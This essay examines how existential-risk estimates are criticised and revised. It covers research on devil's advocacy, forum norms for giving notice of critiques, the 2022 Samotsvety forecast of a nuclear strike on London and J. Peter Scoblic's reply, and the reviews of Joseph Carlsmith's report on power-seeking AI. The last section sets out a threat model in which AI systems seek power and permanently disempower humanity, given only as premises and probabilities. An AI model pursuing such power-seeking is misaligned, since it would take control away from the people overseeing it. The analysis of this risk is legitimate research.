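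In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) summarise earlier work in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to shore up their initial view. Their own study compared sincere dissent with a devil's advocate who used the same words. The group knew that the advocate held the view being argued, knew that the advocate held the opposite view, or did not know the advocate's opinion. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions of the role on the quantity and quality of the solutions that people produced. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

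Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar with 201 employees and managers, rather than students, in groups of three. Groups usually look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Including a member who really preferred a different option reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate technique did. Permission to criticise also seems to help. In another study, Nemeth told some groups to debate and criticise ideas, and they generally did better than groups given the usual brainstorming rule against criticism.

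None of these experiments scored probabilities against outcomes, so they measure how people think more than how accurate they become. Devil's advocates can still be useful despite these results, because an error in a calculation is an error whoever finds it. Kent's multiplication would have been just as correct from someone who thought the collider harmless. Sincerity should matter more when the dispute is about judgement, such as how likely a safety argument is to be flawed, because the people who made the estimate then have to take an unwelcome view seriously. A red team for an existential risk estimate ought therefore to include people who really think the number is wrong. They also risk their reputations more than a devil's advocate does, since others will remember what they believed.

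### The rules of two forums

Many public arguments about existential risk estimates take place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. EA donors fund much of the research on existential risk.

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum both show short guidelines next to the comment box, which ask users to explain rather than persuade and to approach disagreement with curiosity. LessWrong's also ask for concrete models and predictions. Many writers open a post with an "epistemic status", a line about how confident they are and how much work lies behind the claim. A critic of a risk estimate can then tell whether a 10% figure came from long modelling or a quick guess. In *Arguing without warning*, the blogger dynomight suggests phrasing objections as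 being about the published text, not its author. Moderators on the Effective Altruism Forum enforce much less than this. They ban people for hostility, rudeness or straying off topic, and they leave up criticism that they consider bad.

The advice closely resembles what the Good Judgment Project told its teams, but nobody has tested it by random assignment on either forum. Forum users also get votes from other users instead of Brier scores, and votes reward whatever the voters already find convincing. The project paid its volunteers $150 at the end of the first year regardless of accuracy, so nobody lost income by annoying a teammate. On the forums, critic and target may depend on the same few funders, which no comment guideline can change.

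### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, published the paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk had developed around a "techno-utopian approach", which treats the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future as the greatest harm. They wrote that few people share the values behind this approach, and that a small, unrepresentative group should not decide for everyone which risks matter.

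Cremer and Kemp's account of how the paper came about drew at least as much attention as the paper. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they wrote that they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over it. They said some people who read drafts had engaged carefully and improved the argument. Others, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders and cost the authors or their institutions money. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified.

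Many replies thanked the paper's authors for publishing it. Others judged it poorly argued, which suggests a more innocent reason for some of the advice not to publish, because a reviewer who thinks a paper is bad will also advise against publishing it. Without seeing the reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice was honest criticism or improper pressure. It could have included both, since a weak paper can also meet improper pressure.

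The paper describes a fear of funders but no threat from one. The difference matters for assigning blame, but much less for the effect on the literature. Researchers who believe a critical paper could lose them a grant have a reason to drop it, even if the funder would have welcomed it. Readers then see too little criticism and may mistake the silence for agreement. A funder who wants to correct this has to do something visible, such as paying for critical work, because researchers won't be reassured by a willingness to hear criticism that they can't see.

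The pressure reached Cremer and Kemp because they had circulated drafts. Whether critics ought to do that became a dispute of its own.

### Should the target see the draft first?

Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement, argued in *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023) that unless a criticism is urgent, its author should show a draft to the organisation concerned, usually a week before publication. The organisation can then publish a reply alongside the criticism. Without notice, its staff must either drop other work to answer or reply late, when many readers will have formed a low opinion of the organisation and moved on. The critic doesn't have to change the draft and can refuse repeated requests for more time. Kaufman made exceptions for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation.

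In Kaufman's best example, a critic of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, disputed its estimate of how much therapy for one person benefits the rest of the household. The critic sent the institute a draft first, and its detailed reply appeared together with the criticism, so outsiders could compare the two. As a warning, Kaufman cites a post questioning a $1.6 million grant by Founders Pledge. Many people would have read the post as exposing corruption, which its author agreed would have been wrong. Readers can correct that impression only if they also see the reply.

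dynomight rejects any obligation to give notice. His main reason is that there is too little careful criticism, because checking other people's work brings little glory. The economist Bryan Caplan published the spreadsheets behind a much-discussed book, and by his own account nobody cared. Anything that makes criticism more laborious will reduce the supply further. dynomight also thinks that private discussion deprives readers. If an author talks a critic out of an objection by email, readers who share the objection never see the answer, and readers who would have rejected the answer never see the objection.

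Commenters on the two forums also raised the problem of trust. One would gladly show a draft to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has answered past critics with technical discussion and cash prizes, but thought that an organisation must first show that it responds well. Another recalled an organisation that promised confidentiality and then, probably by mistake, forwarded a draft to the person its author wanted kept out. An organisation that reacts badly can use the extra week to prepare its defence or pressure the critic. Kaufman's exceptions cover this in principle, but a critic who invokes one publicly reveals that he is afraid, which may invite retaliation. A critic who skips the process because it is too much trouble will look lazy.

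How much criticism would a firm rule lose? Nobody has measured it. One commenter on LessWrong guessed that such a duty would have raised by about 40% the chance that the authors of two valuable critiques stayed silent or published a year late. If a rule prevents a share *d* of all critiques, and the lost ones are as useful as the rest, the remaining ones must become more useful by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-d}$$

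for readers to break even. At *d* = 0.1 an improvement of 11% is enough, which a prompt reply from the target could easily supply. At *d* = 0.4 it has to be 67%. The critiques lost to fear are probably worth more than average, so the true requirement is higher.

This favours a custom that critics can easily opt out of over a rule with penalties, and most practical proposals have taken that form. Kaufman did not want users to vote posts down for skipping the step. Lizka Vaintrob, who worked on the Effective Altruism Forum at the Centre for Effective Altruism, followed with a guide, *Productive criticism* (2023), that includes template emails. It advises critics to state a publication date at the start, say whether they are willing to revise, and cap the number of replies they will answer. Vaintrob confirmed that the moderators would not ban anyone for skipping the step, and she thought the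 strongest argument against a firm norm was that some criticism would never appear. The two forums reacted very differently to Kaufman's proposal, which by one reader's count had 171 points and 5 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, against 19 points and 69 comments on LessWrong.

### Who can afford the procedure

One commenter observed that Kaufman knows many of the movement's leading figures and is protected from most retaliation, so contacting organisations before publishing is easy for him. For others it can be a large part of the work. A Forum writer who posts as Elizabeth emailed 12 addresses before publishing one post that mentioned many organisations.

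Giving notice of a critique can itself lead to a dispute, as it did for Vetted Causes, a small volunteer group that reviewed charities. The group published its first two reviews without warning the charities. In February 2025 it posted *Request for Guidance*, explaining its worries about giving notice and asking the Forum for advice. Users recommended showing drafts, and the group tried this with its next article, about the charity Sinergia. Vetted Causes wrote in a second *Request for Guidance* (VettedCauses, 2025) that it told Sinergia of its plans on 26 March and offered to show it the text 24 hours before publication, or earlier on request. Sinergia later complained that the critics had ignored its request about deadlines. Vetted Causes replied that the emails contained no such request, and that Sinergia, a multimillion-dollar organisation with paid staff, had given the volunteers only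 24 hours with a much longer document.

Anonymity did not protect the group for long either. Readers questioned its motives and criticised it for concealing who ran it, until the founder, Adam Hebert, gave his real name. Readers have reason to ask who a critic is, because they cannot check an anonymous critic's record or interests. But these matter only when readers have to take something on trust. They need very little trust to assess an anonymous critic's recalculation of a published risk estimate if the working is shown, but a lot to accept an anonymous report of private misconduct.

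Vetted Causes closed in November 2025. In the replies to *The End of Vetted Causes*, one user thanked the group for its reviews, while another said it had falsely accused a charity of fraud and had not retracted the accusation when people pointed out the error. If that is true, the accusation was much worse than any missed deadline, and sending a draft would not have excused it.

### The changes of 2025

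By late April 2025, the Forum's moderators had published guidance encouraging critics to contact their targets before posting in almost all cases, with enough notice for the target to reply at the same time. The guidance exempted comments. The moderators also offered to contact the target for the critic and collect its responses, which shifts some of the work and awkwardness from the critic to the Forum. They created no new grounds for a ban, and after publishing the guidance they changed "norm" to "practice" in places to make this clear.

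A user poll on the same subject, *Poll advance notice of critical posts*, defined more precisely which criticism might call for notice. It included accusations of misconduct or a serious lapse in judgement, but generally not mere disagreement. It excluded responses to something the criticised party had recently published, on the grounds that these continue a conversation someone else started.

By that definition, a critic of a newly published existential risk estimate does not have to warn its author. The usual reason for giving notice is also weaker, because an organisation knows things about its own conduct that outsiders do not, whereas an author who publishes an estimate with its full reasoning has already shown the critic the relevant evidence. The critic may still misread the estimate, and sharing a draft with the author can catch that. The critics of a 2022 nuclear forecast and of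 the *AI 2027* timeline model both shared drafts in this way. A critic who cannot spare a week can send only the sentences that restate the estimate, with its date and definition, and ask whether they are accurate. Shendruk's mistake about Hubinger's ten-year horizon is the kind of error such a message would have caught, without giving him any say over her argument.

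## The 2022 forecast of a nuclear strike on London and an expert's reply

In early March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, people in the effective altruism movement were debating whether to leave London and other big cities, and a few had already gone. To help them decide, the forecasting group Samotsvety posted an estimate on 10 March of the risk that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion over the next month. On 26 March, J. Peter Scoblic posted a reply with an estimate about 15 times as high.

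### Eight forecasters and four steps

Eight people made forecasts between 6 and 10 March. Five belonged to Samotsvety, which had won the first two seasons of the CSET-Foretell forecasting competition, and the other three also had good records. They took most of the forecast's structure from an earlier analysis by Jacob Hilton and answered four questions.

- How likely is a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia that kills at least one person in the next month? 0.067%.
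- If there is one, how likely is a nuclear weapon to hit London? 18%.
- If one does, how likely is it that an informed and unbiased person has failed to get out beforehand? 25%.
- What share of the people still there die? 78%.

$$0.00067 \times 0.18 \times 0.25 \times 0.78 \approx 0.000024$$

The published estimate was 24 micromorts. For each step, the group left out the highest and lowest answers and pooled the rest using the geometric mean of odds. The eight forecasters' overall estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. Pooling all of them would have given 3.1, about an eighth of the published figure, because an answer close to zero greatly lowers a geometric mean.

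Samotsvety gave brief written reasons for its forecast. For the first step, the group looked at Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, in which Luisa Rodríguez used historical evidence and the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the risk at 0.38% a year. Samotsvety thought this was too high for the post-Cold War era, because governments had new methods of de-escalation and had learned from close calls. Its forecasters then adjusted upward for the war. One said they started at 0.1% a year and multiplied by ten, which gives about 0.08% a month. For the second step, the group argued that there would be a chance to de-escalate at every stage, and that Russia would expect harsher retaliation for hitting Britain, a nuclear power, than for hitting a country without nuclear weapons.

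Samotsvety also commissioned a check from Clay Graubard, who had followed the war more closely, and linked to his rough comments. He put the chance of nuclear use in Ukraine at 3% and the chance of it then spreading to NATO at 55% (range 10% to 90%). Samotsvety reported that this implied a 1.3% annual chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia, though his central figures multiply to 1.65%, and considered it in line with its own 0.8%.

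### Scoblic's chain

Before writing *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (2022), Scoblic was deputy staff director of the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, where he worked on the approval of New START, the treaty that limits American and Russian strategic warheads. His editor, Josh Rosenberg, worked with Philip Tetlock's research team and was about to invite people to a tournament on existential risk. Rosenberg presented the critique as an example of adversarial collaboration.

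Scoblic gave numbers reluctantly. He saw nuclear war as close to a case of Knightian uncertainty, where past experience provides no statistics. He quoted another specialist, James Acton, who describes himself as a true believer in probabilistic forecasting but says he cannot estimate the probability of nuclear use even to an order of magnitude.

Scoblic first estimated the chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia killing at least 100 troops in the next year. He put it below 10% and took the midpoint, 5%, because the two sides had long avoided direct combat and President Biden had said that American forces would not fight in Ukraine. He gave such a war a 25% chance of turning nuclear, combining his own judgement with the widely varying answers of experts he had consulted. Multiplying the two gives 1.25% a year, or 0.10% a month if the risk is spread evenly. He then put the chance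 of a strike on London at 65% and the chance of failing to escape at 70%, and accepted 78% for the share of people killed.

$$0.00104 \times 0.65 \times 0.70 \times 0.78 \approx 0.00037$$

His answer was therefore about 370 micromorts.

Some of his criticisms were factual, and on those he clearly had the stronger case. Samotsvety's phrase "new de-escalation methods" linked to a Wikipedia page about the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. He pointed out that lessons from close calls reduce the risk only if the two men able to order a launch have learned them, and that historians were still uncovering what happened in the Cuban missile crisis. Most of the arms control agreements that had made each side predictable to the other had collapsed. He also thought the forecasters had misunderstood targeting. American doctrine does not explicitly target civilians, but Russian doctrine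 provides for strikes on "administrative and political centers", and many of Britain's are in London.

These points had less effect on the numbers than the space they take up in the critique suggests. They led him to raise Rodríguez's 0.38% to 0.65% for a year without the war in Ukraine, but he did not use that figure in his chain.

### Splitting the gap

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
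| Nuclear exchange in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| London hit | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| No escape beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Death of those still there | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death (micromorts) | 24 | 370 | 15 |

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the strike on London accounts for nearly half of the gap, escape for more than a third, and the exchange itself for about a sixth. The expert and the forecasters hardly disagreed about the chance of nuclear war, though someone who saw only the two totals would probably have guessed that they did.

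The two sides agree on the last step because Scoblic and Rosenberg discussed the forecast with Samotsvety before posting it. Scoblic at first thought the 78% described a single tactical weapon. He doubted the figure because, in an online simulator, killing that many people took a one-megaton bomb over central London. He thought a tactical weapon would immediately kill about 8%. Samotsvety explained that the figure covered a range of attacks, including attacks with several strategic warheads, and Scoblic then found 78% reasonable.

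If he had used the 8% in his chain, his total would have been 38 micromorts. The two sides would have seemed almost to agree, because a misreading would have hidden a real disagreement in the opposite direction.

### When to leave

The question about escape was still ambiguous after the exchange of drafts, because the published wording, "informed and unbiased actors are not able to escape beforehand", allows two readings. Samotsvety was thinking of readers who watch for danger signs and leave early. Scoblic thought the question was whether people could get out once NATO and Russia were already using nuclear weapons on each other and much of London was trying to leave at the same time.

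In the comments, Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin explained what the group had meant and pointed to Robert Wiblin's list of triggers for leaving London. Scoblic agreed that anyone following such a list would be much more likely to escape, but he doubted that many readers would do so, since some of the triggers might keep them out of the city for months.

thezvi worked through the same steps in May and found both answers fair. He thought a 25% chance of failing to escape was about right for someone who leaves when NATO and Russia start a conventional war, and 70% for someone who waits for the first nuclear weapon. He had both figures in front of him, so this is not an independent check, but it shows how two people can give those answers without disagreeing about the world. Part of the difference may still be real. If escalation is fast, even cautious people have less time, and Scoblic expected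 it to be faster than the forecasters did.

### Do two corrections close the gap?

Sempere and Yagudin claimed that two corrections together explained the order-of-magnitude difference between the forecasts. One was the escape question, which accounted for a factor of about three. The other was how Rodríguez had pooled her estimates. She used a plain average, which gave 0.38%, but they argued that best practice is the geometric mean of odds, which gives 0.13%. They thought this could account for a further factor of 1.5 to 3.

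One set of estimates can produce both averages if a few of them are much higher than the rest. Take two invented estimates, 0.74% and 0.023% a year. Their plain average is 0.38%, which is little more than half the higher one. For the geometric mean, the odds are 0.0074/0.9926, or about 0.00746, and 0.00023/0.99977, or about 0.00023. Then

$$\sqrt{0.00746 \times 0.00023} \approx 0.0013$$

which is a probability of 0.13%. Forecasters who think that one of the two sources is right, but have no idea which, should use the plain average. The geometric mean makes more sense if both sources are trying to measure the same thing and each is likely to be out by some factor in either direction. I find the second assumption more natural for a mixture of experts and forecasters, though calling it best practice makes the choice sound more settled than it is.

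The correction was meant for Scoblic's estimate but does not apply to it. He got 1.25% by multiplying 5% by 25%, and neither figure comes from Rodríguez, so replacing her 0.38% with 0.13% does not change his 370 micromorts. Scoblic made this harder to see by thanking the forecasters for the point, saying that it would lower his probability of nuclear war "a bit", and admitting that he had not examined her analysis in detail.

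| Corrections applied to Scoblic's estimate | Micromorts | Multiple of Samotsvety's 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 15 |
| Escape | 132 | 5.5 |
| Escape, and a cut of 1.5 for the baseline | 88 | 3.7 |
| Escape, and a cut of 3 for the baseline | 44 | 1.8 |

Only the escape correction is justified, so the estimates still differ by a factor of about 5.5. Even the most generous version of the reply leaves a factor of almost two, and it does so oddly, by dividing the expert's 1.25% by three. That gives 0.42% a year, about half of Samotsvety's own 0.8%. The expert's first step would then be too low by the forecasters' standards, which would offset part of the disagreement about the second. Samotsvety had no need to explain away his first step anyway, because it had already accepted Graubard's 1.3% as in line with its own estimate.

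The reply also said that adjusting for escape put Scoblic's estimate within the range of the group's own forecasts. But the highest of those was 112.5 micromorts, so his adjusted estimate of 132 is just outside the range.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a better account of the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). He called the escape step a "fake disagreement" and halved Scoblic's estimate to allow for it, which left 185 micromorts compared with Samotsvety's 24. He saw that the two sides gave similar chances of a small nuclear war but very different chances that it would grow. But he misreported Samotsvety's estimate as 24 micromorts per week instead of per month. That error would give a reader deciding whether to stay in London a monthly risk of about 104 micromorts, more than four times Samotsvety's actual estimate.

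### After the first warhead

The factor of 3.6 between 18% and 65% accounts for most of the remaining gap. Both figures estimate the chance that London would be hit after Russia and NATO had exchanged nuclear fire, which depends on whether governments can stop a nuclear war after it has started. Scoblic objected that strategists have argued about this since the beginning of the Cold War with very little data, and that 18% meant an 82% chance that London would be spared. He thought the forecasters had taken a confident position on an open question and given poor reasons for it.

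He thought even odds would be reasonable but went higher for several reasons. Neither side wants to lose its weapons on the ground, so each has a motive to fire first if it believes the other is about to. Leaders would have minutes to decide, and people under attack want to punish the attacker. He also cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise always ends in global nuclear war. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the people who design an exercise strongly influence how it ends.

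Sempere and Yagudin replied that an open question does not call for a probability near 50%. They listed four ways a nuclear exchange might go: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or escalation to places like London. Someone with no idea which would happen should give each a 25% probability. They argued that the probability of escalation to London should be even lower, because a strike there would probably bring one on Moscow, which gives both governments strong reasons to avoid it.

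Scoblic replied that the 25% depends on how the outcomes are listed. Containment could be split into several outcomes: on one battlefield, in one region, in the whole of Ukraine, or in Ukraine and its neighbours. Each added outcome lowers the chance of a strike on London, while listing only two, contained and not contained, raises it to 50%. He is right that ignorance alone cannot justify the number, but the same objection undermines his own remark that even odds would be reasonable. The estimate therefore has to rest on the specific reasons on each side.

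thezvi supplied one that neither side had used. In the Cold War, both sides expected NATO to lose a conventional war in Europe unless it resorted to nuclear weapons. By 2022 the Russian army had done so badly in Ukraine that NATO could expect to win without them, and could therefore respond to a tactical strike with conventional force and sanctions. Escalation to the strategic level would then mostly require Putin to choose it and his subordinates to obey. thezvi put the chance of this step at 23%, near the forecasters' figure.

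People draw opposite lessons from the record of near misses, so it does not settle the question. Tegmark, whose October estimate gave runaway escalation a 70% probability, took them as evidence that both countries are better at escalating than at de-escalating. A commenter on Samotsvety's post quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who finds them weirdly reassuring. If each of many crises had come very close to war, one of them would probably have led to it, so they cannot all have been as close as they looked. Sandberg's argument has some force for accidents and false alarms, but it is little guide to what happens after a first detonation, because nobody has yet had to stop a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

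The dispute can only raise the estimate so far. If escalation to London were certain, 24 micromorts would become about 130.

### A commenter, a bet and a concession

Some of the best arguments appeared in the comments on the original post, before Scoblic's critique came out. One commenter guessed that Samotsvety's forecast was 10 to 100 times too low, because the group seemed to be using the base rate for an ordinary month and this was obviously not one. The commenter compared this to using the yearly average to estimate the chance that a flight will be cancelled during a winter storm.

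Yagudin answered with a limit on how much a crisis can raise the risk. Let *b* be the average monthly risk and *c* the chance, seen from a year earlier, of events in Ukraine turning out this badly. The average has to cover the bad months as well as the calm ones, so

$$\text{risk in the crisis} \le \frac{b}{c}$$

For the risk to be 100 times the average, *c* would have to be under 1%. Yagudin thought a reasonable forecaster would have put the chance of a serious worsening above 10%, given Russia's past behaviour, which would limit the increase to a factor of ten. The commenter called this a good argument, dropped the claim of two orders of magnitude, and edited the first comment so that later readers would see the change. The commenter kept the claim of one order of magnitude and later added a reference to Scoblic's critique in support.

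Samotsvety also offered the commenter a bet. If the true risk was 100 times the group's figure, NATO and Russia had a 6.7% chance of exchanging nuclear fire within the month. The group was willing to stake $15,000 against $1,000 that they would not. The commenter would lose $1,000 with probability 1 − *p* and gain $15,000 with probability *p*, so the bet breaks even when

$$15{,}000\,p = 1{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{16} = 6.25\%$$

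Someone who believed the probability was 6.7% would have expected to gain about $70 by accepting the bet. At 0.67%, ten times Samotsvety's figure, the expected result was a loss of almost $900. The commenter replied that two orders of magnitude had been an upper bound and asked about odds for one order of magnitude. Fair odds at 0.67% are about 148 to 1, so the group would have had to stake nearly $150,000 against the same $1,000.

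Winning a bet on nuclear war is of little use if the loser is dead or the money is worthless. The forecasters therefore proposed that the person who doubts the catastrophe pay at the start. The doubter would hand over $15,000 and get back $16,000 a month later if nothing had happened. The believer could spend the money in the meantime and would never repay it if the catastrophe came. This amounts to a loan at 6.7% a month, and most people can borrow at a lower rate. The forecasters replied that a believer should then take both the cheaper loan and the bet. But a person who has already borrowed all they want at a lower rate has little use for more at a higher one. Refusing such a bet may therefore reflect a person's finances more than their beliefs. The forecasters' offer is more informative, since they stood to lose $15,000 if they were badly wrong.

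One forecaster made an awkward admission in the same thread. He thought there was a 25% chance that the group's estimate was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was 100 times too low. Another commenter did the sum:

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 100 = 7.75$$

By his own account, then, his estimate should have been almost eight times higher. He decided he had overstated his doubts and cut them to about 10% and 0.5%. He accepted that his estimate should still roughly double, but the published figure stayed at 24.

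The estimate also stayed at 24 after a correction about missile defence. Sempere had given London a 5% chance of being hit if a nuclear exchange occurred, partly because he thought defences might intercept the missile. A commenter who knew the systems politely explained that London has no such defence, and Sempere promptly raised his figure to between 8% and 10%. The total didn't change because his answer was the lowest on that step and the pooling method had already discarded it. He acknowledged that the correction might lead other forecasters to change their answers and raise the total to 30.

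Samotsvety handled most of this well. It thanked Scoblic, promised to discuss his analysis at its next meeting, and added links to his critique and to thezvi's estimate to the original post. Its note about Scoblic was less satisfactory. There, Samotsvety attributed his higher estimate to the escape question and the averaging of Rodríguez's figures, and concluded that the review was on the whole "a good sign for us". It added in a parenthesis that some forecasters had shifted their views somewhat on other disagreements, but readers had to follow the link to learn that the largest was about escalation.

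### Londoners or policymakers

Scoblic also objected to the forecast's tone. Samotsvety had converted 24 micromorts into about ten hours of lost life, which he said equates the apocalypse with a brief nap every day. Counting lost hours also leaves out most of what a nuclear strike would do. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, but their lost working years are a poor measure of how the attacks changed American politics. Scoblic was 95% sure that policymakers would ignore forecasts written in such bloodless terms. He also worried that an official who did take notice might read 0.067% and conclude that nuclear war is not an urgent problem.

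A commenter who otherwise liked the critique thought this part missed the purpose of the post. The commenter had used the forecast to advise friends and family on when to leave town, and expressing the risk in hours of life let them weigh it against the trouble and expense of renting a place elsewhere for a month. The commenter would have used different language in a paper for the RAND Corporation, the defence think tank. Scoblic had already conceded that Samotsvety was not writing to persuade policymakers.

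On the other side, Paul Ingram, who had worked on nuclear weapons policy for thirty years, highlighted Scoblic's closing point that people must imagine a nuclear war as well as calculate its probability. He thought this applied to every global catastrophic risk.

I think the commenter is right about the March post. Samotsvety said whom it was writing for, and people deciding whether to leave need a unit they can compare with what they would lose by leaving. The unit itself doesn't trivialise the risk. Scoblic's own 370 micromorts convert to about 160 hours, or almost a week of life for one month in London. Estimates written to influence governments may be exaggerated. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, written that October, surveyed figures from 10% to 25%, including a 16.8% that matches Tegmark's, and judged that some were probably inflated to put pressure on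 policymakers.

A reader then asked Scoblic whether he was avoiding big cities. He answered that he lived a few blocks from the White House, was not suggesting evacuation, and would happily attend a conference in London. He expected conventional fighting to come before a nuclear strike and serve as a warning. His calculation left this out because, for simplicity, he spread the annual risk evenly over twelve months, though he noted that the current month was safer than one in which NATO and Russia were at war. Although their estimates were far apart, he and the forecasters both advised Londoners to stay for now and watch for a trigger.

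### The October update

Samotsvety (2022) updated the forecast in October with seven forecasters, only four of whom had taken part in March. The estimated monthly chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London rose from 0.012% to 0.019%. The new chain of events started with Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, followed by spread beyond Ukraine. It did not include the conventional war that Scoblic had wanted as a first step.

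If his critique had changed the forecasters' view of escalation, their estimate of the chance of a strike on London after the conflict spread should have moved toward 65%. It was 18% in March. In October it was 14% for a strike within a month and 23% for one within a year. The comparison is rough because the panel changed, and individual one-month estimates ranged from 0.2% to 99.85%, so some forecasters may have changed their estimates a lot without affecting the pooled figure. But there is no sign that the critique shifted the group on the main point of disagreement.

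Scoblic's reply may have affected how the forecasters presented their work. He had complained that their reasons were unclear, and they published their reasons in October in response to feedback. They did not say whose feedback it was, but it may have included his. They also printed every individual answer, so outsiders could check their work. One reader saw by eye that a pooled figure did not fit the answers listed under it, and Sempere found that he had left one forecaster out.

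Another reader tested whether each forecaster's answers were consistent. The forecasters had estimated the chance of a strike on London in October both directly and in steps, and for four of the seven, the direct answer was at least eight times the product of the steps' probabilities. Those four also failed at least one of his other checks. He concluded that the pooling was mainly filtering out answers that people had not thought through. Sempere replied that the inconsistencies were partly a result of working fast, and that the method was designed to discard such outliers.

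The update misreported Scoblic's own forecast as a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia in the next month, which with his 65% implied a 3.2% chance of a strike on London. His 5% was for a conventional war within a year. He put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 0.10% a month, which implied about 0.07% for London, so the update overstated his figure by a factor of almost fifty. The group had seen his chain before publication and argued over it at length, which makes the error hard to excuse and suggests that even friendly opponents should copy each other's numbers directly from the written forecast.

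Only one number in the update can be traced to his critique. In the template for calculating personal risk, Samotsvety set the chance of escaping London at 50%, down from 75% in March. When a reader asked why, Sempere said it was a default value and mentioned the group's earlier 75%, the critic's 30% and thezvi's 50%. The reader pointed out that the critic's 30% was for people who stay until NATO and Russia are firing nuclear weapons at each other. The reader thought the figure should be closer to 75% for anyone who planned to leave as soon as Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, as Samotsvety was now recommending.

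## Joseph Carlsmith's AI risk report: paid reviews and prizes for changing an estimate

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), released the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six probabilities to estimate the chance that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seizing power before 2070, and put it at about 5%. Open Philanthropy then commissioned reviews of the report, and later offered prizes for changing its own staff's estimates.

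### Six premises

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. Timelines: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with more power. 65%.
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build such systems. 80%.
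3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy. 40%.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. 65%.
5. Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. 40%.
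6. Catastrophe: the loss of power ruins humanity's long-term prospects. 95%.

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He gave the third premise only 40%, partly because he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. On the fifth, he thought a trillion-dollar disaster might shock the world into acting, though he was far from certain.

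Carlsmith also acknowledged that his total was rough. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't explain why in the note or specify which of the six probabilities had changed.

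### Twelve reviewers

In December 2021 Carlsmith published the reviews, with his replies and a table of the reviewers' probabilities, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He later added reviews by Eli Lifland and Ben Levinstein. The ten named reviewers were nearly all philosophers or people already working on AI risk. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist also wrote a review but declined to have it published in this form.

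| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
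| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
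| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares answered a shorter version with three premises, so most of his row is blank. The computer scientist may have misread the last premise.

The reviewers' highest total is almost four million times their lowest. The median is just under 3%, the mean is about 17%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.3%. None of these figures is much use as a consensus, because each depends heavily on whom Open Philanthropy asked. Three more reviewers as worried as Soares would have raised the median to 9%. Carlsmith admitted in the report that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being concerned about it. The reviewers were a more varied group, and being chosen by his employer did not make them agree with him.

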